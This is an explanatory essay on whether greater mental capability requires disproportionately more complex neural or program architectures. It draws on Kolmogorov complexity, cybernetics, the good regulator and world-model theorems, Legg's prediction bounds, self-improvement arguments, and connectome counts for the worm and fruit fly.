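# Do more capable minds need proportionally more complex neural architectures?

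## The claim and the meanings of complexity

Researchers in neuroscience, the theory of computation and artificial intelligence (AI) all study how complex a mind's machinery must be for what the mind can do. A common view is that a more capable mind needs a more complex brain or program, and that each further gain in capability takes its designer more work than the last. Capability here means the range and difficulty of the tasks that a mind or system can do. People raise this view mainly in debates about AI, as a reason to doubt that machines will quickly become much smarter. The argument has three steps.

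1. A mind must match the complexity of whatever it understands.
2. Nervous systems bear this out, from the roundworm with its few hundred nerve cells to the frontal cortex of mammals, a region at the front of the brain that serves planning and the control of behaviour.
3. Each gain in capability is therefore a disproportionately harder design problem.

The steps have separate histories. Step 1 is familiar from the saying that if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, traced it to a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, with using it around 1938. For step 2, a popular comparison in National Geographic runs from a microbe that makes very simple decisions about how to swim, through a worm with a few hundred neurons and more behaviours,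 to people, who have a hundred billion or so neurons and a wider range of responses. However, the comparison uses the whole human brain and includes no claim about design. The writer Ramez Naam puts step 3 bluntly, saying he thinks a mind of intelligence 2 is probably more than twice as hard to create as a mind of intelligence 1. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake", the claim that understanding a natural system gets harder the deeper one looks, is closely related.

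### Brains and artificial networks

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and, when enough arrive together, sends an electrical pulse down a fibre called the axon. The pulse acts on other neurons at synapses, junctions whose strength changes with experience. Much of an animal's learning consists of these changes. In mammals, a folded sheet of neurons called the cerebral cortex covers most of the brain. The human cortex is about two millimetres thick and would cover four sheets of typing paper if flattened, according to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*. The frontal cortex is the front part of this sheet. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and no cortex, so comparing the worm with the frontal cortex means comparing one animal's entire nervous system with a single region of another's.

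Artificial neural networks began as a drastic simplification of all this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron in 1943 as a logic device that is either on or off. A unit in a modern network takes in numbers, multiplies each by another number called a weight, adds up the results and passes on a value that depends on the sum. The weights correspond roughly to synaptic strengths. Training adjusts them, usually over many examples, to improve the network's outputs. The units in most such networks are nearly all alike, whereas real neurons vary greatly.

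The architecture of a brain or network is the design it has before any learning, including the kinds of parts, their arrangement and the rules by which they learn. Experience or training then adds learned content. Alan Turing relied on this division in 1950, when he considered how to write an intelligent program. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reviews Turing's estimate that, at his own pace of a thousand digits of program a day, writing an adult mind directly would take about sixty workers fifty years. Turing proposed to program a child's mind instead and then teach it, in the hope that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "Rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Hall estimates that the teaching would take some fraction of one adult's time for twenty years, which is less than 1% of the labour of direct programming.

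### Four things the word can mean

"Complexity" has a poor reputation even among people who study it. Cosma Shalizi's lecture slides, *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), quote Rolf Landauer's verdict that most measures of it are "conspicuously vacuous". Four meanings of the term matter for brains and networks.

The simplest meaning of complexity is the number of parts, which are neurons and synapses in a brain and units and weights in an artificial network. By that measure a heap of sand is very complex. A second meaning is the number of kinds of parts. By this measure the heap is simple, but it is hard to decide what makes two parts different, and biologists who sort neurons by shape get a different count from those who sort them by gene activity. A third meaning is the length of a description from which a person or a process of growth could build the architecture. A fourth is the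 amount of learned content.

Kolmogorov complexity (K) defines an object's description length exactly, as the length of the shortest program that produces the object. *Complexity and intelligence* (Parisi, 2018) gives a 60-digit number that looks patternless but equals 11^57, so a program of a few characters can print it. Most numbers can't be shortened this way. For a second number, of 58 digits, the best program Parisi can offer simply writes out the digits, and there is a reward of 1,000 euros for anyone who finds a much shorter one. The choice of programming language matters little for long objects. A Fortran program can run in Pascal if one puts a Fortran compiler in front of it, and the compiler adds the same fixed length whatever the object.

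A small example shows how the four meanings differ. Suppose a builder has sixteen kinds of unit, so that naming one kind takes 4 bits, and wants to arrange 1,000 units in a row.

| Arrangement | Parts | Kinds of part | Description of the design | Learned content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit drawn at random | 1,000 | 16 | about 4,000 bits | none |
| The sixteen kinds in strict rotation | 1,000 | 16 | tens of bits | none |
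| One unit repeated 1,000 times | 1,000 | 1 | tens of bits | none |
| One unit repeated 1,000 times, each with a switch that experience sets | 1,000 | 1 | tens of bits | up to 1,000 bits |

The random row has no shorter description than the full list. "Repeat this unit 1,000 times" is short, and it hardly lengthens as the row grows: a million needs only about ten more binary digits than a thousand. A thousandfold increase in size therefore costs ten bits of design. The last row of the table is the one most like a brain or a trained network, and there the finished object can hold far more information than the plan for building it. (The table takes the sixteen blueprints as given. If the builder had to specify every kind of unit from scratch, more kinds would mean a longer description.)

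K is easier to define than to measure, because no program can find the shortest program for every object. Parisi proves this by contradiction. If such a program existed, we could use it to find the first object, in some agreed order, whose complexity is exactly one million bits. But that instruction would itself describe the object, and it is only a little longer than the twenty bits needed to write "one million", so the object's complexity would be far below one million bits. Any figure for a brain's K is therefore an upper limit, set by the shortest description found so far. Shalizi remarks in *Complexity Measures* that writers on complexity solemnly present K and then set it aside as useless in practice. It is still useful here for distinguishing the length of a plan from the size of the thing built.

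### Difficulty of design

Design difficulty, the work needed to find a design, is separate from all four meanings of complexity. The random row in the table has the longest description but takes no skill to produce, because the builder just makes a thousand random draws. A design can also have a very short description and still be hard to find.

Parisi prints a six-line program that shows how. It starts from the number 1, multiplies by 5⁷, keeps the remainder after dividing by 2³¹ − 1, and repeats this about two billion times, which produces some 8 gigabytes of numbers that look random. But the program has a flaw. Because 7 divides evenly into 2³¹ − 2, multiplying by a seventh power must bring the sequence back to its start within 306,783,378 steps, so the output goes through the same cycle at least seven times. If the multiplier is 7⁵ instead, the sequence runs through all 2,147,483,646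 possible values before it repeats. The two programs have the same number of characters, but to prefer the second, somebody had to know some number theory or search through the candidates. A good cipher is a more extreme example, since its rules may fit on a page, but finding rules that withstand attack can take experts years.

Hall described a mind's learning machinery similarly in 2007, writing that Turing may have been right that the necessary program is comparatively small, but that finding it seemed to need a cleverness that had eluded the field for half a century.

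People also confuse the resources needed to run a design with the difficulty of finding it. A short program may finish quickly, as a random-number generator does, or need a great deal of computation, as one that prints a million digits of pi does. An object's "logical depth" is the running time of the shortest program that produces it. The human brain makes up 2 percent of body weight but uses 20 percent of the body's energy at rest, and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian, in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, thinks it very likely that adding brain cells brings diminishing returns. That would limit size, but it wouldn't show how hard the next design is to find.

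Arguments for step 3 often borrow from computational complexity theory, which studies how the computing time for a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Gwern Branwen objects in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that results showing problems to be intractable mostly concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is a standard example of a problem that becomes intractable as it grows, yet people have solved cases of up to 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the best possible. Designing a mind may or may not allow such shortcuts. Calling the problem "exponentially hard" does not settle the question, because a mind can be better than existing ones without being optimal.

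Design difficulty is also different from the difficulty of explaining a brain that already exists. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Steven Byrnes doubts that scientists will, in the foreseeable future, explain everything that even the simplest worm's nervous system does at the level of its parts. He argues that people can still build a machine on the brain's general principles without such an explanation. If Byrnes is right, slow progress in understanding the worm's nervous system is weak evidence for step 3.

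### What "disproportionate" means, and how to test each step

Let *C* be capability as measured by some named test, and *D* the total work needed to find a design that reaches it. If *D* grows as *C* to the power *k*, then design difficulty is proportional when *k* = 1, so that twice the capability takes twice the work, and disproportionate when *k* is greater than 1. The same definition applies to architecture, with description length in place of *D*. *Why AI may not foom* represents each improvement by two numbers, the factor by which it multiplies performance and the intellectual labour it requires. If each improvement is 10%, the labour rises by 10% from one improvement to the next even when difficulty is proportional, and by 21% when *k* = 2. So observing that each advance took more labour than the one before is not enough to establish step 3.

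The definition also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Squaring every score halves *k*, although the machines have not changed. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so "twice as intelligent" is meaningless without a test on which twice the score means twice as much of what the test measures. The same problem affects David Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which assumes that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

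The steps can now be tested, though step 1 first requires a definition of "understand". If understanding a thing means reproducing it in every detail, step 1 is close to true by definition, because the mind must then contain a full description of the thing. But learned content could supply that description, so nothing would follow about the architecture. A counting argument in Parisi's account of learning machines supports a weaker version of the step. For rules that give a yes-or-no answer to ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 possible input patterns and so 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. A machine with 100 adjustable switches has at most 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so it cannot learn most of them. A small machine can therefore learn only some rules, and its architecture determines which.

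The world, however, is not an arbitrary rule. Stephen Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* describes brains as compressing the world's complexity and extracting only certain features, which is the opposite of matching it. A structured subject that no compact learner could usefully grasp, however much data and time it had, would be evidence for step 1. A system whose architecture can be described briefly, but which predicts or controls something with a far longer description, would be evidence against it.

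Some defenders of step 1 appeal to theorems instead. A program that can determine whether each program up to a certain size will ever stop must itself be about that large, and Shane Legg has proved a related result about programs that predict sequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence* accepts the first result but denies that it supports step 1. The result limits what a program of a given size can solve, and most programs of that size solve far less. Adding random bits to a program raises its K without making it any better at mathematics, so greater complexity does not imply greater ability. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* similarly objects that an argument from K against self-improving machines would also rule out evolution and a child's learning.

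Two animals are too few to establish the trend in step 2. Many different relationships between complexity and capability would fit both the worm and the mammal, which also differ in size, body, lifespan and how much they learn. Supporting the step would require data from many species showing that the description length of the nervous system, and not only its number of neurons, rises at least in proportion to performance on the same tests. Large differences in capability between animals built on nearly the same plan would count against it, as would a capable animal with a comparatively simple design. *All animal intelligence was shaped by just 5 leaps in brain evolution*, an article by biologists in The Conversation, traces the varieties of animal intelligence to five major changes in what brains can compute. If this is right, capability may depend more on a few reorganisations than on a steady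 increase in complexity.

Step 3 does not follow from the other two, because a longer description need not be harder to find. It needs its own evidence from records in which equal gains on a fixed test took more and more labour, by a larger margin than proportionality allows. Gains that took steady or falling amounts of labour would be evidence against it, as would a single design change that took little labour and opened up a wide range of new abilities. John von Neumann, in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy (2015), thought complexity had a critical threshold, which would break any simple proportion between effort and result. Byrnes goes furthest in this direction, guessing in *Foom & Doom 1* that a new kind of AI could go from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence with something like 0 to 30 person-years of research, and admits that the belief is unusual. Michael Nielsen, in LibreTexts'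 *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence*, argues more cautiously that science has often found a few simple ideas behind things that first looked hopelessly complex, in reply to the many people who think the variety of human thought rules out a simple algorithm for it.

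## What theory says a predictor or controller needs

The oldest mathematical support for the idea that a mind must match what it understands comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals that took shape in the 1940s and 1950s. A thermostat, an automatic pilot and a brain are all regulators, which protect something, such as a room's temperature or an animal's blood volume, from disturbances. Cyberneticists tried to count how many different things a regulator must be able to do. Later work examines what information a regulator must have. The most exact results concern programs that predict sequences, and give a minimum length for the program.

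### Counting responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ross Ashby starts with a game between two players, D, who stands for the disturbance, and R, the regulator. D picks a row of the table below. R sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
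| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, row 3 no longer offers an *a*, and R has to put up with at least two different outcomes. With only one column left, all three letters turn up. The general rule is easy to prove as long as no letter appears twice in the same column. R can then get a given outcome at most once per column, so *r* rows and *c* columns leave at least *r*/*c* different outcomes. Ashby called the number of distinct possibilities "variety". Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, as *Ashby Ch 11*, an online summary of the chapter, works out:

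variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator needs one more bit of response for each extra bit of disturbance to hold the outcome steady. The required variety of responses, measured in bits, therefore grows in proportion to the variety of disturbances, and no faster. Ashby's short version, as given by the Cybernetics Society, is "only variety can destroy variety". For example, eight disturbances (3 bits) against four responses (2 bits) leave at least two outcomes (1 bit).

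It also leaves open how long a description of the regulator must be. In one of Ashby's exercises, the outcome is *R* − 2*D*, where *D* is the disturbance and *R* is the regulator's response, both whole numbers. The regulator can keep the outcome at 37 by following the rule *R* = 37 + 2*D*. This rule is equally short for three possible disturbances or a million, although with a million it produces a million different responses. The regulator would need a list only if the right responses followed no pattern, and each of the million entries would then take about 20 bits. The amount of architecture needed to handle a given variety of disturbances therefore depends on how regular they are.

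The condition about repeated letters matters too, because many real situations break it. Ashby describes a butler who doesn't know which of three guests is coming to dinner. Sherry suits both men and gin suits the woman, so two drinks are enough for three guests. A tortoise's shell is a more extreme case, since one fixed response turns bites, blows and falls into the same harmless outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a bacterium that copes with quite a complex environment using only two actions. It seeks food and avoids poisons by moving at random more often or less often.

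Such solutions have a drawback. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, point out that a poisonous animal needs no information about its predators but has to keep making poison even when none are around. Ashby contrasts the tortoise with a fencer without armour, and his law applies to the fencer, who must watch the opponent and answer each thrust with a different parry.

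The economist Friedrich Hayek made a stronger claim in *The Sensory Order* (1952), that anything which classifies objects must have a more complex structure than the objects have. He regarded the mind as a classifying apparatus, and explanation as a kind of classification in which the brain builds a model of many elements together. His proof also relies on counting. He measures an object's complexity by the number of classes it belongs to, and the apparatus's complexity by the number of different responses it can make. If an object may or may not belong to each of *n* classes, there are 2ⁿ kinds of object to tell apart, so 20 classes require about a million responses. A simpler example is a machine that sorts things by length. Each thing has only one length, but the machine must respond differently to many lengths. Hayek concluded that a brain can never fully explain a brain as complex as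 itself, and so can never fully explain its own workings.

However, Hayek compares the properties of a single object with the machine's responses to every object it might meet. The difference in complexity disappears if we count parts on both sides. Twenty detectors that each test for one property can produce 2²⁰ different patterns, so a machine with twenty parts can classify objects with twenty properties. Similarly, a machine that sorts objects by length can handle more lengths if it has a longer ruler.

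Even in Hayek's view, the supposed limit on a mind's ability to explain itself does not limit what it can build. The limit applies only to explaining the detail, and Hayek called the general understanding that remains possible an "explanation of the principle". For example, someone may understand how waves form and still be unable to predict the shape of a particular wave at a particular place on the ocean. Hayek wrote that knowing the principle on which the brain works might still enable people to build a machine that fully reproduces the brain's action and predicts what a brain will do.

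*Naturalism and teleology*, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996), proposed the "environmental complexity thesis", a biological account in which the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with complexity in its environment. The thesis does not specify how much a nervous system must grow as that environment becomes more complex.

Bacteria offer a rough test of whether there is such a rate. Lyon reports in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017) that microbiologists already accept that a species with more signalling proteins, which carry information from outside the cell to its inner machinery, faces a more complex ecology. But she warns that the number of these proteins is not always a reliable guide to the complexity of the bacterium's behaviour. Looking back after two decades in *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith still saw value in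 the thesis, but called it a mistake to have placed it firmly on one side of a wider dispute between theories that explain organisms from the outside and those that explain them from within. Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos, in one of the papers he was replying to, doubted that environmental complexity is the best explanation of how animals first came to coordinate sensing with movement.

### Whether a controller must contain a model

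Variety concerns what a regulator can do. A stronger version of step 1 is that the regulator must also contain a copy of what it regulates. The source usually cited for this is a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). They concluded from it that a living brain, so far as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment, and they hoped this would found a "theoretical neurology".

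Their setting has a system in some state *S*, a regulator that takes an action *R*, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. Disturbances such as wind affect *S*, the movements of the bird and the gun. *R* is what happens in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is where the shot goes. They call a regulator optimal when it minimizes the entropy of *Z*, a measure of how widely the outcomes scatter.

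The proof first supposes that a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the more common outcome would make the distribution of outcomes less even and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose randomly only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always choosing one of them. It then follows a fixed rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model.

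*A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with three equally likely states. If the regulator takes either of two actions with equal probability in one of the states, it gets one outcome five times in six and another one time in six, so the outcomes have an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If it always takes the action that leads to the first outcome, the entropy falls to zero.

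The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Conant and Ashby admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, and dismiss those as unnecessarily complex. So the word "every" in the title is wrong even on their own account, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. The theorem also uses "model" in a weak sense. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, observes that it shows the regulator is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then acts on it. The regulator need not work out the state internally. A rule that assigns the same action to every state would qualify, if that action were always best.

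Low entropy is also an odd standard of success. *a straightforward explanation* borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F, which counts as good because the temperature hardly varies. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. One commenter on the post objects that an ordinary thermostat senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome, and never measures the weather outside. Conant and Ashby had argued that such a device still gets information about the disturbance, but only after the disturbance has passed through the system. They considered this method inferior because the temperature must go wrong before the device can correct it. The commenter replies that feedback forms a loop and the theorem's diagram has none. Animals rely heavily on feedback, so the dispute bears on how far the theorem applies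 to brains.

Even taken at face value, the theorem provides little support for the view that minds must be as complex as the world. The simplest optimal regulator assigns one action to each state of the system, and many states can share an action. It therefore needs at most as many actions as the system has states, and often far fewer.

Virgo and colleagues repair the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. A heating system that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C is an example. They prove that an observer can always describe such an agent, however complicated, as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as signals come in. But the beliefs belong to the observer's description as much as to the agent, and they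 may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain the many lifelike programs and robots in artificial life research that do their tasks with no apparent internal model.

A trivial model is enough for a simple task, but there is a much stronger result for agents that pursue many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) set out to settle whether the roboticist Rodney Brooks was right that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. They define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

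Their proof makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any of them to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, and doesn't change over time. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness. It can take on composite goals such as "fix the machine by these steps in this order, or else find an engineer". The depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence it can handle. For every goal up to that depth, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent.

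From such an agent, an outsider can work out the transition probabilities by asking it to choose between pairs of incompatible sub-goals. Each choice reveals which of the two the agent is more likely to achieve, much as a gambler's choices between bets reveal the odds the gambler believes in. For a transition whose true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

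If an agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one on goals up to 101 steps deep, the probability estimate recovered from it for an event with an even chance is off by at most 0.1. At a depth of 401 steps, the limit falls to 0.05. Long-range competence therefore requires an accurate model even in an agent that often fails. The limit is too loose to show the same for rare events. For something that happens once in a thousand tries, the first agent's estimate can be off by about 0.006, six times the probability itself, so the agent need not have learned that the event happens at all. The requirement doesn't apply to agents that optimize only the immediate result of their next action, since Richens and colleagues prove that nothing useful about the transition probabilities can be recovered from them.

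*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), from Dovetail Research, relaxes some of the assumptions. It extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to settings with more randomness. It also shows that the agent need only be good at goals that combine two alternatives. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that people can read one into any rule for choosing actions.

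This is the best support control theory gives step 1, but it supports a claim about information, not about architecture. The proof holds however the agent was built or trained, so the model may be entirely learned. The model can also be short. An environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions has 10 million transition probabilities, but if the states are squares on a floor and the actions are single steps, a couple of sentences can specify them all.

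### Predicting every sequence up to a given complexity

To prove what a designer must build into a learner, we have to remove the learner's other limits. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, does this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His predictors are programs with unlimited time, memory and data that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however late that happens. Because a predictor can take as long as it needs to learn from the data, the length of the shortest one that learns a sequence measures how much must be built in.

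If a program can generate a sequence, then a predictor only slightly longer than that program can predict it. The predictor counts the symbols so far, runs the program until it has produced one more, and outputs that symbol. But much shorter predictors often do as well. For example, no program much shorter than a million bits can generate a random string of a million bits followed by endless 0s, but a program that always predicts 0 makes no mistakes after the random part. A slightly more complex predictor can learn any repeating sequence, even one whose repeating block is a million random bits. It has to store the block in memory as learned content, but its own code stays tiny. So a simple predictor can learn some sequences that are arbitrarily more complex than itself, which counts against step 1.

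No predictor can learn everything, though. For any given predictor, the proof shows how to build a sequence that defeats it. The first symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses before it has seen any data, and each later symbol is the opposite of what it guesses from the symbols so far. For example, a predictor that guesses 0 at the start and afterwards expects the last symbol to repeat is wrong at every step of the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

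| Record so far | Predictor's guess | Next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The predictor is wrong every time, even though a child could continue the sequence correctly. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and reversing its output. The program consists of the predictor plus a short instruction, so the sequence is at most a fixed number of bits more complex than the predictor. Guessing at random does not solve the problem, because the program can estimate which symbol the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one. The predictor then does no better than a coin toss.

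Suppose a predictor learns every sequence whose complexity is at most *n* bits. It still gets some contrary sequence wrong, so that sequence's complexity must be above *n*. But the contrary sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's own complexity must be at least *n*, minus a fixed constant. In Legg's words, "only very complex algorithms can be truly powerful predictors".

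Legg also shows that a predictor of about this length is enough. Among all programs of *n* bits or fewer, some number *h* produce endless sequences, and the rest stop or get stuck. The designer builds the value of *h* into the predictor. To guess the next symbol after *k* symbols, the predictor runs all the programs side by side until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 symbols. It then finds one whose output matches the record so far and copies that program's next symbol. When the record is short, these *h* programs may include some that will later stop. Once the record is long enough, only the endless programs can produce *k* + 1 symbols, and the only ones that still match the record are those that produce the right sequence.

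The predictor uses the number *h* to determine when to stop waiting. Without it, the predictor could not distinguish a slow program from one that will never write another symbol. Since there are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of *n* bits or fewer, writing *h* down takes at most about *n* + 1 + 2 log₂(*n* + 1) bits.

| Predicts every sequence up to | Least possible length of predictor | Length that is enough |
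|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | about 1,000 bits | about 1,021 bits |
| 2,000 bits | about 2,000 bits | about 2,023 bits |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,041 bits |

(Each length leaves out a constant that does not depend on *n*.)

### What the theorem means for design

The table shows that doubling the complexity of the sequences a predictor can handle doubles the predictor's length, apart from a few bits. This growth is proportional, so in the notation of step 3 the exponent *k* for description length is 1. The theorem therefore doesn't show that each gain in capability needs a disproportionately more complex mind, although some people cite it for that view. It does support the weaker view that no short program can be a fully general predictor. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts every computable sequence and has a very short definition, avoids the bound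 only because no program can carry it out.

The word "every" matters because a predictor that learns every sequence up to a given complexity must also learn the ones constructed to defeat simpler predictors, and a mind might never meet these. Legg's later results show how strange they are. One fixed, short predictor can learn any sequence, however complex, if some program generates it and, from some point on, always reaches the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the symbols so far.

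A sequence that needs a long predictor must therefore be extremely slow to produce. Whatever method generates it, there are infinitely many positions *n* at which the *n*th symbol takes at least 2ⁿ steps. If the hundredth symbol is one of these, a computer performing a billion billion steps a second needs about 40,000 years to reach it. Weather, prey and other people produce their behaviour much faster than that. So the theorem does not require a long predictor for any process that runs at a practical speed, provided the predictor has enough time to compute.

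The short predictor has to run an astronomical number of programs for each guess, which no brain or computer could do. Legg points out that the contrary-sequence argument still works if complexity includes running time, because reversing one symbol adds little complexity under any reasonable measure. A predictor with limited time for each guess will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly more time to generate than the predictor takes to guess. This limits creatures that compete with one another, since an opponent that can simulate a creature's every choice can always do the opposite. The opponent needs more computing, but not necessarily a more complex design. Legg suggests that a realistic theory would restrict both the predictor and whatever produces the sequence, and would also consider how quickly the predictor learns, but he admits that the analysis would be much harder.

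The number *h* also shows that a short design can be impossible to find mechanically. At *n* = 1,000, *h* takes up about 1,021 bits, roughly as much as 128 characters of ordinary text, and the rest of the predictor is a short program that anyone could write from Legg's description. But no general procedure can compute *h* from *n*. If one existed, the designer could replace *h* with the procedure and the value of *n*. Writing *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, so the predictor would be far shorter than the theorem allows.

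Legg also proves that any consistent formal system has a limit beyond which it cannot prove, of any particular predictor, that it learns every sequence up to *n* bits. If there were no such limit, a program could search through all possible proofs for one of this kind and print the predictor. The program would be short, because it only has to contain *n* and the rules of the formal system. The predictor would then have a short description too, which for large *n* contradicts the theorem. Legg puts the limit at around *n* = 1,000 for reasonable formal systems.

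Legg's results are the closest theory comes to supporting step 3, but the support is awkward. If design gets harder by degrees, each gain should take more work than the last. Legg's results instead show a limit beyond which proof can't help. That limit applies to guaranteed success on every sequence in a class, and evolution has never needed guarantees or proofs. Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly a matter of experiment.

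### Whether a program can write a more complex one

Some critics of self-improving AI use Kolmogorov complexity (K) more directly. If a program *p* writes a program *q*, then "run *p*, then run what it wrote" fully describes how *q* behaves, so K(*q*) is at most K(*p*) plus a constant for the extra instruction. They conclude that a machine can never write a successor more complex than itself, and therefore never a more intelligent one.

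The inequality is correct, and with Legg's theorem it limits what a short program can write without outside input. A program *q* that learns every sequence up to *n* bits has a complexity of at least about *n*, so a program that writes *q* without such input must also have a complexity of at least about *n*.

However, it applies only to a *q* that *p* alone specifies. A few lines of code can print every possible string of a million bits, and nearly all of those strings are vastly more complex than the code. Describing one of them requires specifying which one. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same point with the universe, whose physical laws might fit into something like 500 bits. Describing the Earth alone takes far more, because the description must also specify where the Earth is in the universe. Picking out a good design is therefore the hard part,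 since complex designs are easy to produce.

Greater capability does not always need greater complexity. A program that stores a thousand measured positions of a planet is longer than one that stores the equation of its orbit, and it is worse at predicting where the planet will be next year. Yudkowsky imagines a program that simulates evolution among 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner. If complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces something, the winner can be no more complex than the code for the contest, however intricate its body. A civilisation that arose in such a simulation and spent trillions of years on science would still have a complexity of perhaps 400 bits. That is less than the complexity of a paragraph describing it, so this measure does not capture what people mean by intelligence.

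One reason for this odd result is that K ignores running time. Suppose a program learns the board game Go by playing against itself. A version that plays one practice game before facing an opponent would lose to a beginner, yet its code differs by only a few characters from that of a version that plays 10²⁰. K also doesn't distinguish a program that has already done its practice from one that still has to do it. Similarly, a million copies of a program working together have only about 20 bits more complexity than one copy.

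K also counts everything that follows from a program's contents as already known. The axioms of arithmetic fit on a page and imply infinitely many theorems, most of which nobody has proved. A machine can become more useful by proving more of these theorems, or by finding a faster way to reach the same conclusions, without adding to its complexity. No real program draws all the inferences its knowledge allows, so there is a lot of room for this kind of improvement.

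The bound does not hold once a program takes in data from outside. Reading a gigabyte of measurements can add up to 8 billion bits to what the program stores, whatever the length of its original code, and training an artificial network adds information to its weights in this way. The argument against self-improvement is right that some facts have to come from observation. A program with no data about a coin toss cannot work out how the coin landed by rewriting itself. This counts against a machine that is meant to learn about the world without observing it, but most people who discuss self-improvement do not have such a machine in mind.

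Outside data matters less in mathematics than in other fields. Yudkowsky argues that a sealed program with unlimited memory could write out every experience it might have, along with its own reactions, so it would learn hardly any mathematics from an actual experience that it could not have reached alone. In mathematics, then, the bound on a closed system holds in principle, but it is only an upper limit. Yudkowsky would be astonished to see a Turing machine (an idealised simple computer) with 500 internal states that could tell which machines of up to 50 states will ever stop, though the bound allows for machines ten times that size. A program so far below the limit can improve a great deal before its complexity holds it back.

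## Nervous systems from the roundworm to the frontal cortex

Step 2 relies on the gap between the roundworm's few hundred neurons and a mammal's millions or billions. But neuron number is only one of the four meanings of complexity. Another is the number of kinds of part, which biologists can now check in the worm, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human using detailed wiring diagrams and cell atlases.

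### Neurons, synapses and types in four species

Every adult hermaphrodite worm has the same 302 neurons. John White and colleagues, who published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, sorted them into 118 classes by shape and connections, so a typical class has two or three members, often a left and a right copy. The number of synapses differs between reconstructions of this wiring. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* uses one with 6,393 chemical synapses, where one cell releases a substance that acts on the next, and 890 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. *Synaptic polarity and sign-balance prediction using gene expression data* uses another, with 20,589 chemical synapses.

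The fruit fly is the most complex adult animal for which biologists have a complete connectome, a map of neurons and their synapses. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (Schlegel, Yin and colleagues, 2024) sorts the 139,255 neurons of a female's brain into 8,453 types. About 15.1 million connections link pairs of these neurons. Most connections consist of only a few synapses, and there are roughly 50 million synapses in all. A newer map covers a male's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. It contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Software traced the neurons through electron microscope images, and people then spent the equivalent of 44 years correcting its mistakes.

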